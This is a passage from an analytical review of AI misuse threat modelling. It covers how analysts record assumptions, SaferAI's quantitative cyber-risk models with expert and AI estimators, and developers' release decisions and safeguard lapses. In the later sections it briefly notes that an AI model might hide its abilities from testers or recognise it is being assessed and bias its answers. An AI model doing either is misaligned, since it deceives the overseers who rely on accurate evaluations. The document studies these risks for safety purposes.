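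Participants stated how an assumption affected the threats for only about 30% of the assumptions. A typical entry was just "passwords are encrypted", and the researchers had to work out from the rest of the threat model which threats it had removed. In a few entries, participants stated the effect but not the reason for it, as when one wrote that repudiation by the print service "poses no threat".

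The researchers judged 39 of the students' assumptions implausible, along with one of the experts'. One student assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, but the reports revealed who had received and read a document. The 39 made up only 6.5% of the students' assumptions, but 23 of the 91 student threat models contained at least one.

Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both the condition and its effect whenever an assumption excludes a threat, so that the team can bring the threat back if the condition proves false. When an assumption explains why a threat is included, they would record the assumption next to that threat.

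### What the student study can show about AI

The study's percentages are weak evidence about AI developers. Most participants were students, many of them new to STRIDE, and they analysed one ordinary program under a time limit. The limit may have encouraged them to exclude threats, though Van Landuyt and Joosen argue that companies are short of time too. The five experts excluded threats even more often, but that is too small a group for a reliable comparison.

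The participants also had an easier task than someone modelling AI misuse. They had a diagram of the part they were analysing, and 98% said they knew the system well enough. In a misuse threat model, many of the most important assumptions are about who the attackers are, what they want and what they can already do. Only about 9% of the assumptions in the study referred to the attacker, even indirectly, so it provides little evidence about how people handle assumptions of this kind.

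People can start from identical materials and still write down very different assumptions. An assumption can remove a threat from a threat model in much the same way whether the subject is payslips or weapons. Anthropic gave nuclear weapons low priority because it thinks access to materials limits attackers more than lack of knowledge does. Murray and colleagues set the chance of an unlisted attack route to zero. If either assumption is wrong, somebody has to reconsider everything it excluded, which is much easier with a record of the exclusions.

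### Shostack's template

Shostack's 2014 book on threat modelling includes a template for recording assumptions. As Van Landuyt and Joosen describe it, each entry states the assumption in free text and has fields for "Impact if wrong", "Who to talk to" and "Who's following up". Shostack also recommends tracking the checks in the team's existing bug tracker, so that an unchecked assumption stays on someone's to-do list.

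The example entries below concern the disputed assumption that a lack of tacit knowledge limits novices. The one-year figure is invented.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A novice working alone with the best available AI model needs at least a year to learn a particular laboratory step |
| Impact if wrong | More novices could complete the pathway. The team must redo every low rating that depends on their lack of skill |
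| Who to talk to | People who teach the technique to beginners, and researchers who run uplift trials |
| Who's following up | One named analyst, who checks again whenever a relevant trial reports its results or a stronger model comes out |

Under ODNI's advice on indicators, the record would also include a result that would disprove the assumption, such as a trial in which several novices learned the step within three months. An eight-week trial like the one in 2025 could disprove the assumption if participants succeeded, but their failure could not confirm it, because they might have succeeded in month five.

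The template doesn't prevent vague entries. An analyst could write "novices lack skill" in the top row and "higher risk" in the next, and fill every field without writing anything a reader could check. The "Impact if wrong" field would be more useful if it listed the scenarios that were excluded because of the assumption, as Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend.

### SecureDrop's public list

SecureDrop is open-source software that news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources. The project publishes its assumptions in SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, grouped by the person or thing they concern. For example:

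- The source obtains an authentic copy of Tor Browser, which helps hide who is visiting a site.
- The journalist follows the project's guidelines for handling documents.
- The computer for reading submissions has no network connection.
- The news organisation is prepared to resist demands to identify its sources.
- The encryption methods are as secure as experts believe.

A newspaper can check several of these assumptions before it installs SecureDrop. Its lawyers, for example, can say whether they would fight a demand for a source's name. The project also describes what happens when some of the assumptions fail. It assumes that its servers are free of malware, but warns that an attacker who took over the main server could read messages between sources and journalists as they arrived. Shostack's "Impact if wrong" field holds the same kind of information, but SecureDrop puts it in a different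 part of the document from the assumptions, so readers have to connect the two themselves.

The list does not record who checks each assumption or when it was last checked. Some entries are also very broad. One is that Tor's own security assumptions are valid, so a reader has to look those up elsewhere.

SecureDrop's threat model is still labelled as covering version 0.3 of the software, although the project has published documentation for release 2.12 (SecureDrop, 2025). The project calls it a work in progress and may well have updated the contents without changing the label, but readers cannot tell which assumptions anyone has checked against the current software.

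Outside testers can challenge a list like this. SecureDrop assumes that journalists act in good faith, but *Pentest Report SecureDrop*, by the security firm Cure53, also considered a journalist who goes rogue or takes a bribe. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* included the threat model itself among the things to test. Some dangers depend on where a newspaper operates. SecureDrop acknowledges that its technical measures cannot stop legal action against a source or journalist, and advises each organisation to consider this in its own threat model.

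### Assumptions in a cyber threat model

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to state four kinds of assumption about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The examples here apply them to the online shop:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools, skills and resources an attack needs | The crook needs a convincing message, a fake login page and someone to buy the card numbers |
| How capable the attackers are | The crook can use common hacking tools but cannot write new ones |
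| Which weaknesses are in scope | The operator's account is in scope, but the bank's own computers are not |
| Which intentions are in scope | The crook wants money and has no interest in destroying the shop |

This covers much of what the students left out, since three of the four rows are mainly about the attacker. The Forum tells companies to keep these assumptions up to date, but it doesn't ask them to record what would change if one were false, or who is responsible for checking it. Its list also omits assumptions about safeguards. One of these, that a non-expert would need sustained help over weeks or months, is central to Anthropic's case for its stronger models.

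The two rows about scope can hide different reasons for leaving something out. The shop's team might ignore sabotage because it believes crooks only want money, or because it ran out of time. New evidence could disprove the belief, but running out of time is no reason to think the shop is safe from sabotage. The W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from a group at the web standards body, says that putting a threat out of scope is a decision about the analysis, which a team should not record as a response to the threat.

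Some assumptions are cautious. MITRE's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) suggests assuming that an attacker can break into a piece of software even if it has no known weakness. The team can then look at what the attacker would do next and what might still stop the attack. If this assumption is wrong, the team has done some unnecessary work, but wrongly excluding a threat means missing an attack, so it makes sense to check the assumptions that exclude threats first.

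### Assumptions nobody notices

Van Landuyt and Joosen's data include only the 640 assumptions that people noticed and wrote down. Nobody knows how many more they made without realising it, and 85% of the students said specifying assumptions was difficult.

Part of the problem is what Shostack (2014), in *Architecting for Success*, calls "creator blindness". People find it hard to see the flaws in something they made, for much the same reasons they struggle to proofread their own writing. Shostack recommends bringing in other people, who spot the bugs faster, and using structured methods that force the creator to look at the work in a new way. W3C suggests asking what threat appears if each assumption is false, but a team can only ask this about assumptions it has already found.

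Hidden assumptions often come to light when somebody connects two systems. According to Microsoft's guidance for developers, combining parts into a larger system often violates the assumptions behind each part. The shop's payment program might be safe as long as only the shop's own computers can reach it, and become unsafe once somebody connects it to the internet. Similarly, an analyst who thinks of an AI model as something that answers questions may assume, without writing it down, that a person will do the laboratory work, but in the *ABC-Bench* demonstration a robot did it.

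### Lists nobody revisits

Even a good list of assumptions goes out of date. Van Landuyt and Joosen point out that attackers become more capable over time and that an organisation's trust in its partners changes. An assumption about what novices can do with AI may be outdated within a few model releases.

Shostack recommends revisiting a threat model shortly before a product ships, in case decisions made during development have made it inaccurate. An AI developer could do the same before each release. But an AI model's effect on the world can also change after its release, as people build better tools for it and get more practice using it, and reviews tied only to releases would miss these changes.

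Security Compass' *Evolving threat modeling for agility and business value* lists, among common failings, pasting in an earlier threat model without thinking about the assumptions behind it. Copying is tempting when a company releases several similar AI models a year and most of the text still seems to fit. A reasonable guess about one AI model can then survive into the report on its third successor, where it may look like an established fact.

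### Caveats too vague to be proved wrong

Some assumptions are worded so that they can never be wrong. In an example from Van Landuyt and Joosen, a team first assumes "sufficient countermeasures" against somebody logging in under a false name, and later replaces this with the assumption that the system checks users' identities. The first version is true by definition, because countermeasures are sufficient only if they keep the attacker out, whereas a tester can quickly check the second.

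Caveats about AI can be too general to be useful. "Considerable uncertainty remains" is true of any new model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. It would be more useful to write that the risk rating assumes novices cannot complete a particular step, that the evidence comes from mid-2025 models, and that a successful trial with newer models would raise the rating. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) asks analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty in this way, and tells them not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

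A precise assumption can still be badly wrong. The figure of one year in the illustration is invented, but it looks more authoritative than "a long time". An analyst who gives a number like that should say where it came from, even if it was a guess.

### Whether writing assumptions down helps

The case for recording assumptions rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. A team cannot recheck an assumption that nobody wrote down. Van Landuyt and Joosen cite earlier work that traces many security weaknesses to invalid assumptions. This shows that assumptions matter, but not that a written list would have caught the invalid ones.

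Their own study could not test this, because all 96 participants had to record their assumptions, which left no comparison group. The researchers also did not measure the quality of the threat models. They found no clear relationship between the number of assumptions in a threat model and the number of threats (p = 0.21), but the number of threats is a poor measure of quality, since a good assumption may rule out a threat that doesn't matter. They call for further research on how assumptions affect threat modelling.

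Evidence from intelligence work is also indirect. ODNI requires agencies to review their reports against its standards, but a report can follow every rule and still reach the wrong conclusion. The directive cites no evidence that following it makes judgements more accurate. Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) agreed that the directive's underlying ideas also apply in the private sector. Their agreement is useful professional opinion, but they were not testing the standards.

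The Frontier Model Forum argues that stating assumptions keeps an AI threat model transparent and realistic, but it doesn't compare threat models that state their assumptions with ones that don't. Such a comparison would be hard to make because the field has no validated measure of how good a threat model is. Yskout and colleagues had already found that threat modeling for ordinary software lacked one too.

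Keeping track of assumptions takes real work, according to surveys of software developers that Van Landuyt and Joosen cite. Recording the few assumptions that would change a rating seems worthwhile even without evidence from a trial, because it takes little time and lets other people check them. The case for keeping hundreds of entries up to date is much weaker.

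## How estimates and their uncertainty are put into numbers

Some analysts put a number on each part of a pathway and multiply the numbers together, because knowing a threat model's assumptions may not be enough to tell how much harm to expect. SaferAI has done this in detail for cyberattacks, and a team at the University of California, Berkeley has sketched a different kind of calculation for phishing. Many of the numbers are experts' guesses, so analysts spend much of their effort tracking how uncertain they are.

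### Four factors multiplied together

Murray and colleagues calculate the risk from one scenario with four factors:

annual risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × harm per successful attack

In an example with invented numbers, ten criminals each attempt two attacks a year. An attack has three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. All three steps succeed in 10% of attempts (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), so the 20 attempts a year lead to two successful attacks on average, and the annual risk is $2 million.

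Suppose the 0.4 is a guess, and the analyst thinks the true value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The annual risk then ranges from $1 million to $4 million. If the number of crooks could also be anywhere from 5 to 20, the range widens to between $500,000 and $8 million. Each guess is uncertain by a factor of four, and multiplying them makes the answer uncertain by a factor of 16.

The probability for each step must also assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Take 100 shops like the online shop. At 50 of them the operator would type the password into a fake page, and at 40 the operator would overlook a strange login. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 gives an estimate of 20 shops where an attack would work, but people who are careless about one thing are often careless about another. If 35 of the 40 operators who would overlook a strange login would also give away the password, the attack works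 at 35 shops. The second step's probability is therefore 35 out of 50, or 0.7, because the crook only reaches that step with operators who have given away the password.

This 0.7 is a conditional probability. Statisticians write it P(B | A), the probability of B given that A has happened. With conditional probabilities, the multiplication is exact:

P(every step succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

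In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to estimate each step assuming the attacker had completed the one before. The arithmetic is right only if the experts do this, and someone who thinks about the strange login by itself will answer 0.4.

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a shorter formula, which Murray and colleagues quote:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

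An assessor needs only three numbers for this method, and Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands that span orders of magnitude instead of exact values. They rate severity separately and combine it with likelihood in a ten-level scale. The method is quicker and needs less evidence. However, the last number covers everything from the first deceptive message to the stolen money, so an assessor cannot tell from the result which step AI has made easier.

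### From a baseline to a range

SaferAI's method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Divide each scenario into the factors of the equation.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

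Murray and colleagues based their baselines on government and police data, security companies' reports and case studies, and an expert reviewed each baseline. Much of the material was two or three years old, which helped because it mostly predates attackers' widespread use of AI. But attackers rarely publish their failures and companies often don't disclose break-ins, so there is little data on how often each step fails. Some of the published explanations for individual estimates end with a warning that the sources are weak.

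The indicators had to be benchmarks that current AI models had not yet mastered. After looking at two dozen, Murray and colleagues chose two with 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or fix real flaws in software. Neither measures how well a model writes a deceptive message, so even the estimates for fraud by email depend on hacking scores. Benchmarks have other limits as evidence of harm, so the method needs experts to turn a score into a probability.

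An expert answers questions of this form: if this is the hardest task that an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to succeed at this step? The expert repeats the estimate for about five tasks, from easy to hard, which gives a rough curve from benchmark score to probability. When a new AI model comes out, analysts can use its score to read a probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

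The experts follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces Delphi to work published in 1963 and lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Under IDEA, experts first make their estimates alone and write down their reasons. The group then discusses the estimates and reasons, and skilled forecasters probe the reasoning. Each expert then gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, and the analysts combine the second estimates.

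For each number, an expert gives four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies in the range. For the chance that the shop's operator gives up the password, an expert might answer 5%, 30% and 12%, with 80% confidence. The confidence figure matters because people mean different things by "plausible". A range of 5% to 30% given with 60% confidence expresses much more uncertainty than the same range given with 95% confidence.

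Collecting these estimates takes a lot of time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario with ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert must give 50 best guesses for a full set, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

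*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a similar combination of expert panels and simulation for biological risk. The panels would matter even more there, because analysts have decades of records on software flaws and break-ins but no biological equivalent. The paper also recommends including bioweapons specialists and biodefence practitioners, since a biosecurity expert who can interpret a benchmark may not know how well the defences work at each stage.

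### Three false numbers

An expert who reviews a finished set of estimates may approve them without scrutiny. Murray and colleagues tested this on one of their reviewers. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the explanations to match, and gave him the result. They warned him that the scenario might contain false values but did not tell him how many or where.

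| Step | Original best guess | False value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Would not expect this step to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer contested all three false numbers. If he had picked three numbers at random, he would have had a 1 in 220 chance of choosing the false ones. But the published log contains his comments on only those three, so readers cannot tell how many of the nine genuine estimates he also disputed. The warning must have made him more suspicious than reviewers normally are. He also objected only mildly to the second false number, even though the researchers had raised that number by 20 percentage points.

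The test involved only one person and three numbers, which is little evidence for Murray and colleagues' conclusion that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. It does give some reason to think that a knowledgeable reviewer will notice a badly wrong estimate. But it doesn't show that the original estimates were accurate, because a reviewer can share the analysts' mistakes.

### Simulating thousands of years

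SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation because multiplying only the experts' best guesses would discard their ranges. A computer picks a random value for each factor, with likelier values, as judged by the expert, picked more often, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times. In the invented example, one run might use 7 crooks and a middle step of 0.6, and the next might use 14 crooks and 0.3. The results form a spread of possible answers. Few are near $8 million, because that requires both values to be at the upper ends of their ranges.

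Each run takes all its values from a single expert. This is sensible because an expert who expects AI to help a great deal with one step will often expect it to help with the others too. Drawing each value from a different expert would mix high and low estimates within a run and make the final spread too narrow.

For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this average:

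average = (minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6

If an analyst's best guess is 10 criminals and the limits are 5 and 40, the average is about 14. The average is higher than the best guess because the upper limit is much further from it than the lower limit is, so reporting only the best guess would understate the expected harm.

The spread in Murray and colleagues' simulation results reflects uncertainty about the average year, and leaves out the luck that makes one year worse than another. If 5% of the runs come out above $6 million, then by the experts' estimates there is a 5% chance that the long-run average is above $6 million. The chance of more than $6 million in damage in a single year could be quite different. Murray and colleagues also note that experts find it hard to account for very rare and very costly attacks when they estimate an average. They think their totals are probably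 too low where such attacks matter, and recommend modelling those attacks separately.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues built one model for each of their nine scenarios. The nine human experts estimated the effects of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the others, the researchers used "AI estimators", copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. One human expert then checked all the AI-generated values for plausibility.

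They compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, when the top models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. That level is now more than a year out of date. The other was a hypothetical model that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

Estimated risk with the AI of 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateurs who commit fraud with deceptive messages. It was significantly higher still with the hypothetical model. The increases followed no consistent pattern by skill, so the risk models do not support a general claim that AI helps beginners more than experts, or the reverse. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. An increase in attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and one reason the AI estimators gave was the greater risk of getting caught.

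In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell below the baseline. The AI estimators reasoned that the tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The average depends on the limits as well as the best guess, so it can fall even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline estimate is 10 attackers, with limits of 5 and 40, for an average of about 14. An AI estimator raises the best guess to 11 but gives much tighter limits of 8 and 14. The average drops to 11, and the calculated risk falls by more than a fifth, even though the estimator's best guess was that AI attracts attackers.

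The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders anyone. The same effect lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, so it may have hidden some uplift there too.

### Disagreements between people and AI estimators

The ransomware scenario is the only one that both people and AI estimators worked on. The AI estimators' probabilities for each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these three quantities are multiplied together, an estimator that was 70% lower on all of them would get a product 97% lower (1 − 0.3³). In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the AI estimators'.

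Eight of the nine results come from AI estimators, whose estimates were much lower than people's in the only case that allowed a comparison. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the AI-generated totals may be systematically too low.

The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while one expert can expect 20 criminal groups and another 2,000. The disagreement about quantities grew as the experts considered more capable AI, which makes sense, since they were guessing about systems nobody had seen yet.

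The AI estimators were less uncertain than the people, especially about highly capable AI, and their answers differed less from one another. This should not make anyone more confident, because five copies of one AI model with different job descriptions have all learned from the same data. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate careers. The AI estimators also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable model than from a less capable one, which should be impossible given how the researchers had defined the tasks.

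Some experts also made odd mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, which suggests that some experts had little sense of when to be unsure.

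*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to AI estimators. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and several of its authors are from SaferAI. It warns of circularity, because the systems that estimate the risk are built in the same way as the systems that pose it. A more capable AI model might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment, which might bias its answers. The paper still calls for researchers to test the approach, because few people understand both AI and the relevant danger.

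Murray and colleagues currently advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but they think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks deserve attention first. That seems right for large differences within a scenario. It is less convincing for comparisons between scenarios, where one estimate may be lower only because an AI estimator gave a tighter range.

### A network for phishing

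A chain of steps is a clumsy way to describe several causes acting at once. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks more fully. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a few possible states, with probabilities that depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks for its calculations, but most of its variables are steps that must all succeed.

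The Berkeley team illustrates the idea with AI-assisted phishing. On the attacker's side, the variables include the AI's command of language, the credibility of the message and the type of attacker. On the defender's side, they include email filtering and how quickly defenders adapt. The final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

Some invented numbers show how such a network works. Suppose that 60% of the fake messages that reach the shop's operator are convincing, and that the operator opens half of the convincing ones and a tenth of the clumsy ones. The operator then opens 34% of them (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1). If a better AI model makes 90% of the messages convincing, the figure rises to 46%. An analyst can also reason backward from the operator's action. If the operator opened a message, the chance that it was convincing is 88% (0.30 / 0.34), up from 60% before the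 analyst knew it had been opened. After an incident, analysts can use this kind of calculation to work out which causes were probably involved.

Jackson and colleagues collect evidence that could supply real figures. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on targeted messages that an AI system had researched and written. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Either result alone would give an analyst a one-sided view of the risk, but a network can include both.

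Other data are harder to use. An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, but the totals do not separate AI's contribution from other changes over those five years. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may overstate threats such as phishing to create demand for security products.

| | SaferAI's cyber models | Berkeley's phishing network |
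|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nine attacks, from the first attempt to the damage | One part of an attack, up to an employee opening an email |
| Main variables | Actors, attempts, success at each step, harm | AI's command of language, credibility of the message, type of attacker, filtering, defenders' adaptation |
| Defenders | Do not respond to attackers' use of AI | Have variables of their own |
| Result | Expected annual damage in dollars | Probability that the email gets opened |
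| Status | Tentative estimates | An illustration, which the researchers call a "toy" |

The phishing network handles defence better, but nobody can yet use it to estimate a risk. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning AI test results into probabilities. A larger network would also need many probabilities. A variable that depends on five others with four states each needs them for 1,024 combinations (4⁵). Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they struggle to represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

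### False precision

At the workshop, experts doubted that the available data justified very detailed models. Jackson and colleagues report that extra detail "may provide a false sense of accuracy" because the results can depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. A figure like $2 million a year looks precise even when one of the numbers behind it was someone's rough guess of "maybe 40%".

In the phishing paper, Jackson and colleagues reply that probability distributions prevent the false precision that single numbers often have. This is partly true, because "between $1 million and $4 million" shows uncertainty that "$2 million" leaves out. But the two ends of the range are also guesses, and the cyber study suggests that some experts are poor judges of their own uncertainty. A range also covers only the uncertainty that somebody has put into it. SaferAI set the chance of an unlisted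 attack route to zero, so that route will not appear in the results however many years are simulated.

Several people at the workshop suggested treating the totals as a minimum, because any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk. It is less clear whether the estimates for SaferAI's individual scenarios are too high or too low. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders do nothing new in response, and both assumptions push the estimates up. Leaving out rare disasters and using cautious AI estimators pushes them down, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

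### Factors that move together

The other main technical complaint is that most models treat their factors as independent. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Jackson and colleagues think independence is rarely justified for AI, because an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong result even when every average is correct. In the invented example, suppose the attack is equally likely to be hard, with 5 crooks and a 5% success rate, or easy, with 15 crooks and a 15% success rate. The averages are still 10 crooks and 10%, and multiplying them with the other factors still gives $2 million. But the hard case costs $500,000 a year and the easy case costs $4.5 million, so the true average is $2.5 million. The product of the averages is too low because an easier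 attack both attracts more crooks and succeeds more often.

SaferAI partly accounts for the dependence between its estimates. Its experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and they assume the same level of AI throughout. However, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success. They also point out that if testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model hides it, all the estimates that depend on its scores will be too low, in every scenario.

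Adding all these connections to the calculation may not improve it, because each one needs its own number. Jackson and colleagues note that uncertainty about those numbers can defeat the purpose of including the connections. A model with fewer factors may be better, even though it describes the attack less fully.

### Disagreements that numbers expose

The best argument for using numbers is that they show people where they disagree. Two analysts can both write that AI gives attackers "significant" help while one means a 10% increase and the other a tenfold one, and they may never notice. If each has to write a number for every factor, they will quickly see that they disagree and whether they differ about the attackers, the steps or the damage.

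In the cyber study, the human experts' numerical estimates showed that they disagreed much more about how many attacks there would be and how much each would cost than about whether a given step would work. This is useful for deciding what to study next, and descriptions in words would probably not have revealed it. Written reasons also matter. When the reviewer objected to the false number for collecting files, he explained that audit logs exist but somebody has to read them. An analyst can learn more from that explanation than from being told only that the number is too low.

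Disagreement between whole models can be informative too. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models for the same risk, as climate science does. Two models might estimate very different annual damages and still agree that one countermeasure works better than another, and for many purposes that agreement may matter more than the damage estimates. But both models can be wrong in the same way, as Murray and colleagues point out, so someone eventually has to compare the predictions with events.

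Checking a threat model's estimates against real events is close to impossible for catastrophes, since the model exists to help prevent them, but it is feasible for ordinary cybercrime. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before controlled trials of AI-assisted hacking. One of their threat models also predicts that ransomware attacks per attacker will rise substantially once AI can do every task in BountyBench, enough for companies that track such attacks to notice. If no rise appears, the researchers will have a reason to look for the wrong number in their model. But AI is improving so quickly that it will be hard to link a change in the crime figures to any particular level of ability.

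## How recorded uncertainty affects safety decisions

A company has to decide whether to release an AI model long before anyone can check its risk estimates against events. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or release if those safeguards were missing. The largest developers now do roughly this, but they often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they also need a rule for doubtful cases.

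### From a threat to a release decision

A threat model first affects what a company tests. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons is called CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The actor and the harm in this definition come from the threat model for known weapons. A trial with students therefore gives much more direct evidence about CB-1 than a benchmark that compares the model with professional virologists.

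The threat model also affects the choice of safeguards. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic summarises the threat model and sets out its filters, monitoring, access controls, bounties for outside hackers, and a process for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. The quick response is useful only if a non-expert needs weeks of sustained help, as the company assumes, because someone who needed a single answer could get it before a jailbreak was fixed two days later.

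Companies can also do more than release a model or hold it back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model that the company released in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them.

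Anthropic's Risk Reports cannot block a release, whatever rating they contain. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers this an advantage because it makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. His reasoning seems right, since staff whose rating could stop a product would be under pressure to write "very low". But the company can also publish an alarming doubt without changing its plans.

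### Safeguards against an unconfirmed danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them, but it could not rule this out, and its rule was to apply the safeguards unless it could show that the model didn't need them. A rule that required proof of danger would have left the model without these safeguards until a test showed that it was dangerous.

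Some simple arithmetic shows why this can be sensible. Adding safeguards is worthwhile, on average, if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L is the expected harm if it has and nobody adds safeguards, r is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is what they cost, including the cost to users. Suppose that p is 10%, L is $1 billion, r is one half and C is $20 million. The safeguards prevent $50 million of expected harm, so they are worth having even though the model is probably harmless. They break even when p is 4%.

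The statement "We could not rule it out" gives no value for p. It would still be true if p were one in a million, in which case the same safeguards would prevent only $500 of expected harm. The statement becomes informative when a company adds which test it would have needed to rule out the danger and how close the model came to passing.

Anthropic was more definite about Claude Mythos Preview, which the model's *System Card* (April 2026) describes as the company's most capable to date. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1 but still called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". These statements are compatible because the risk rating, unlike the threshold, takes safeguards into account. Anthropic had used the same reasoning in February 2026, when it applied the safeguards to its stronger models while recording "significant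 uncertainty" about how much risk they posed.

Once a company treats a model as dangerous, it has less need to find out whether the model really is dangerous and much more need to know that the safeguards are working.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" models

In *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, a December 2025 Bloomberg article, Coulton (2025) reported that OpenAI was similarly assuming its unreleased models could reach the "High" risk level. The company was training models to respond safely to harmful requests, improving their ability to help with cyber defence, and setting up a council of outside security practitioners to advise it.

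Planning this way gives a company time to build safeguards before the test results arrive. But an assumption that covers every new model doesn't help anyone tell the more dangerous ones from the rest. Outsiders did learn something about Opus 4 from Anthropic's decision, because it concerned that particular model.

OpenAI later faced the same kind of decision at the higher threshold. In August 2026 it judged that its model Astra might have reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. This means that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, all without human direction. No earlier OpenAI model had received this classification.

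Here the doubt led to tests that resolved it within a few weeks. Anthropic's doubt about known weapons lasted much longer. The company could not rule out the danger for Opus 4 in May 2025, and still could not for its stronger models in February 2026. Part of the reason is probably that testers can let a model attack a realistic computer network but can't let novices try to make a biological weapon.

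### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, through what it calls human feedback platforms. Its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed that its filters against biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) calls this the most serious disclosure in the report.

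About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations with a model. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Without logs, the conversations never reached reviewers.

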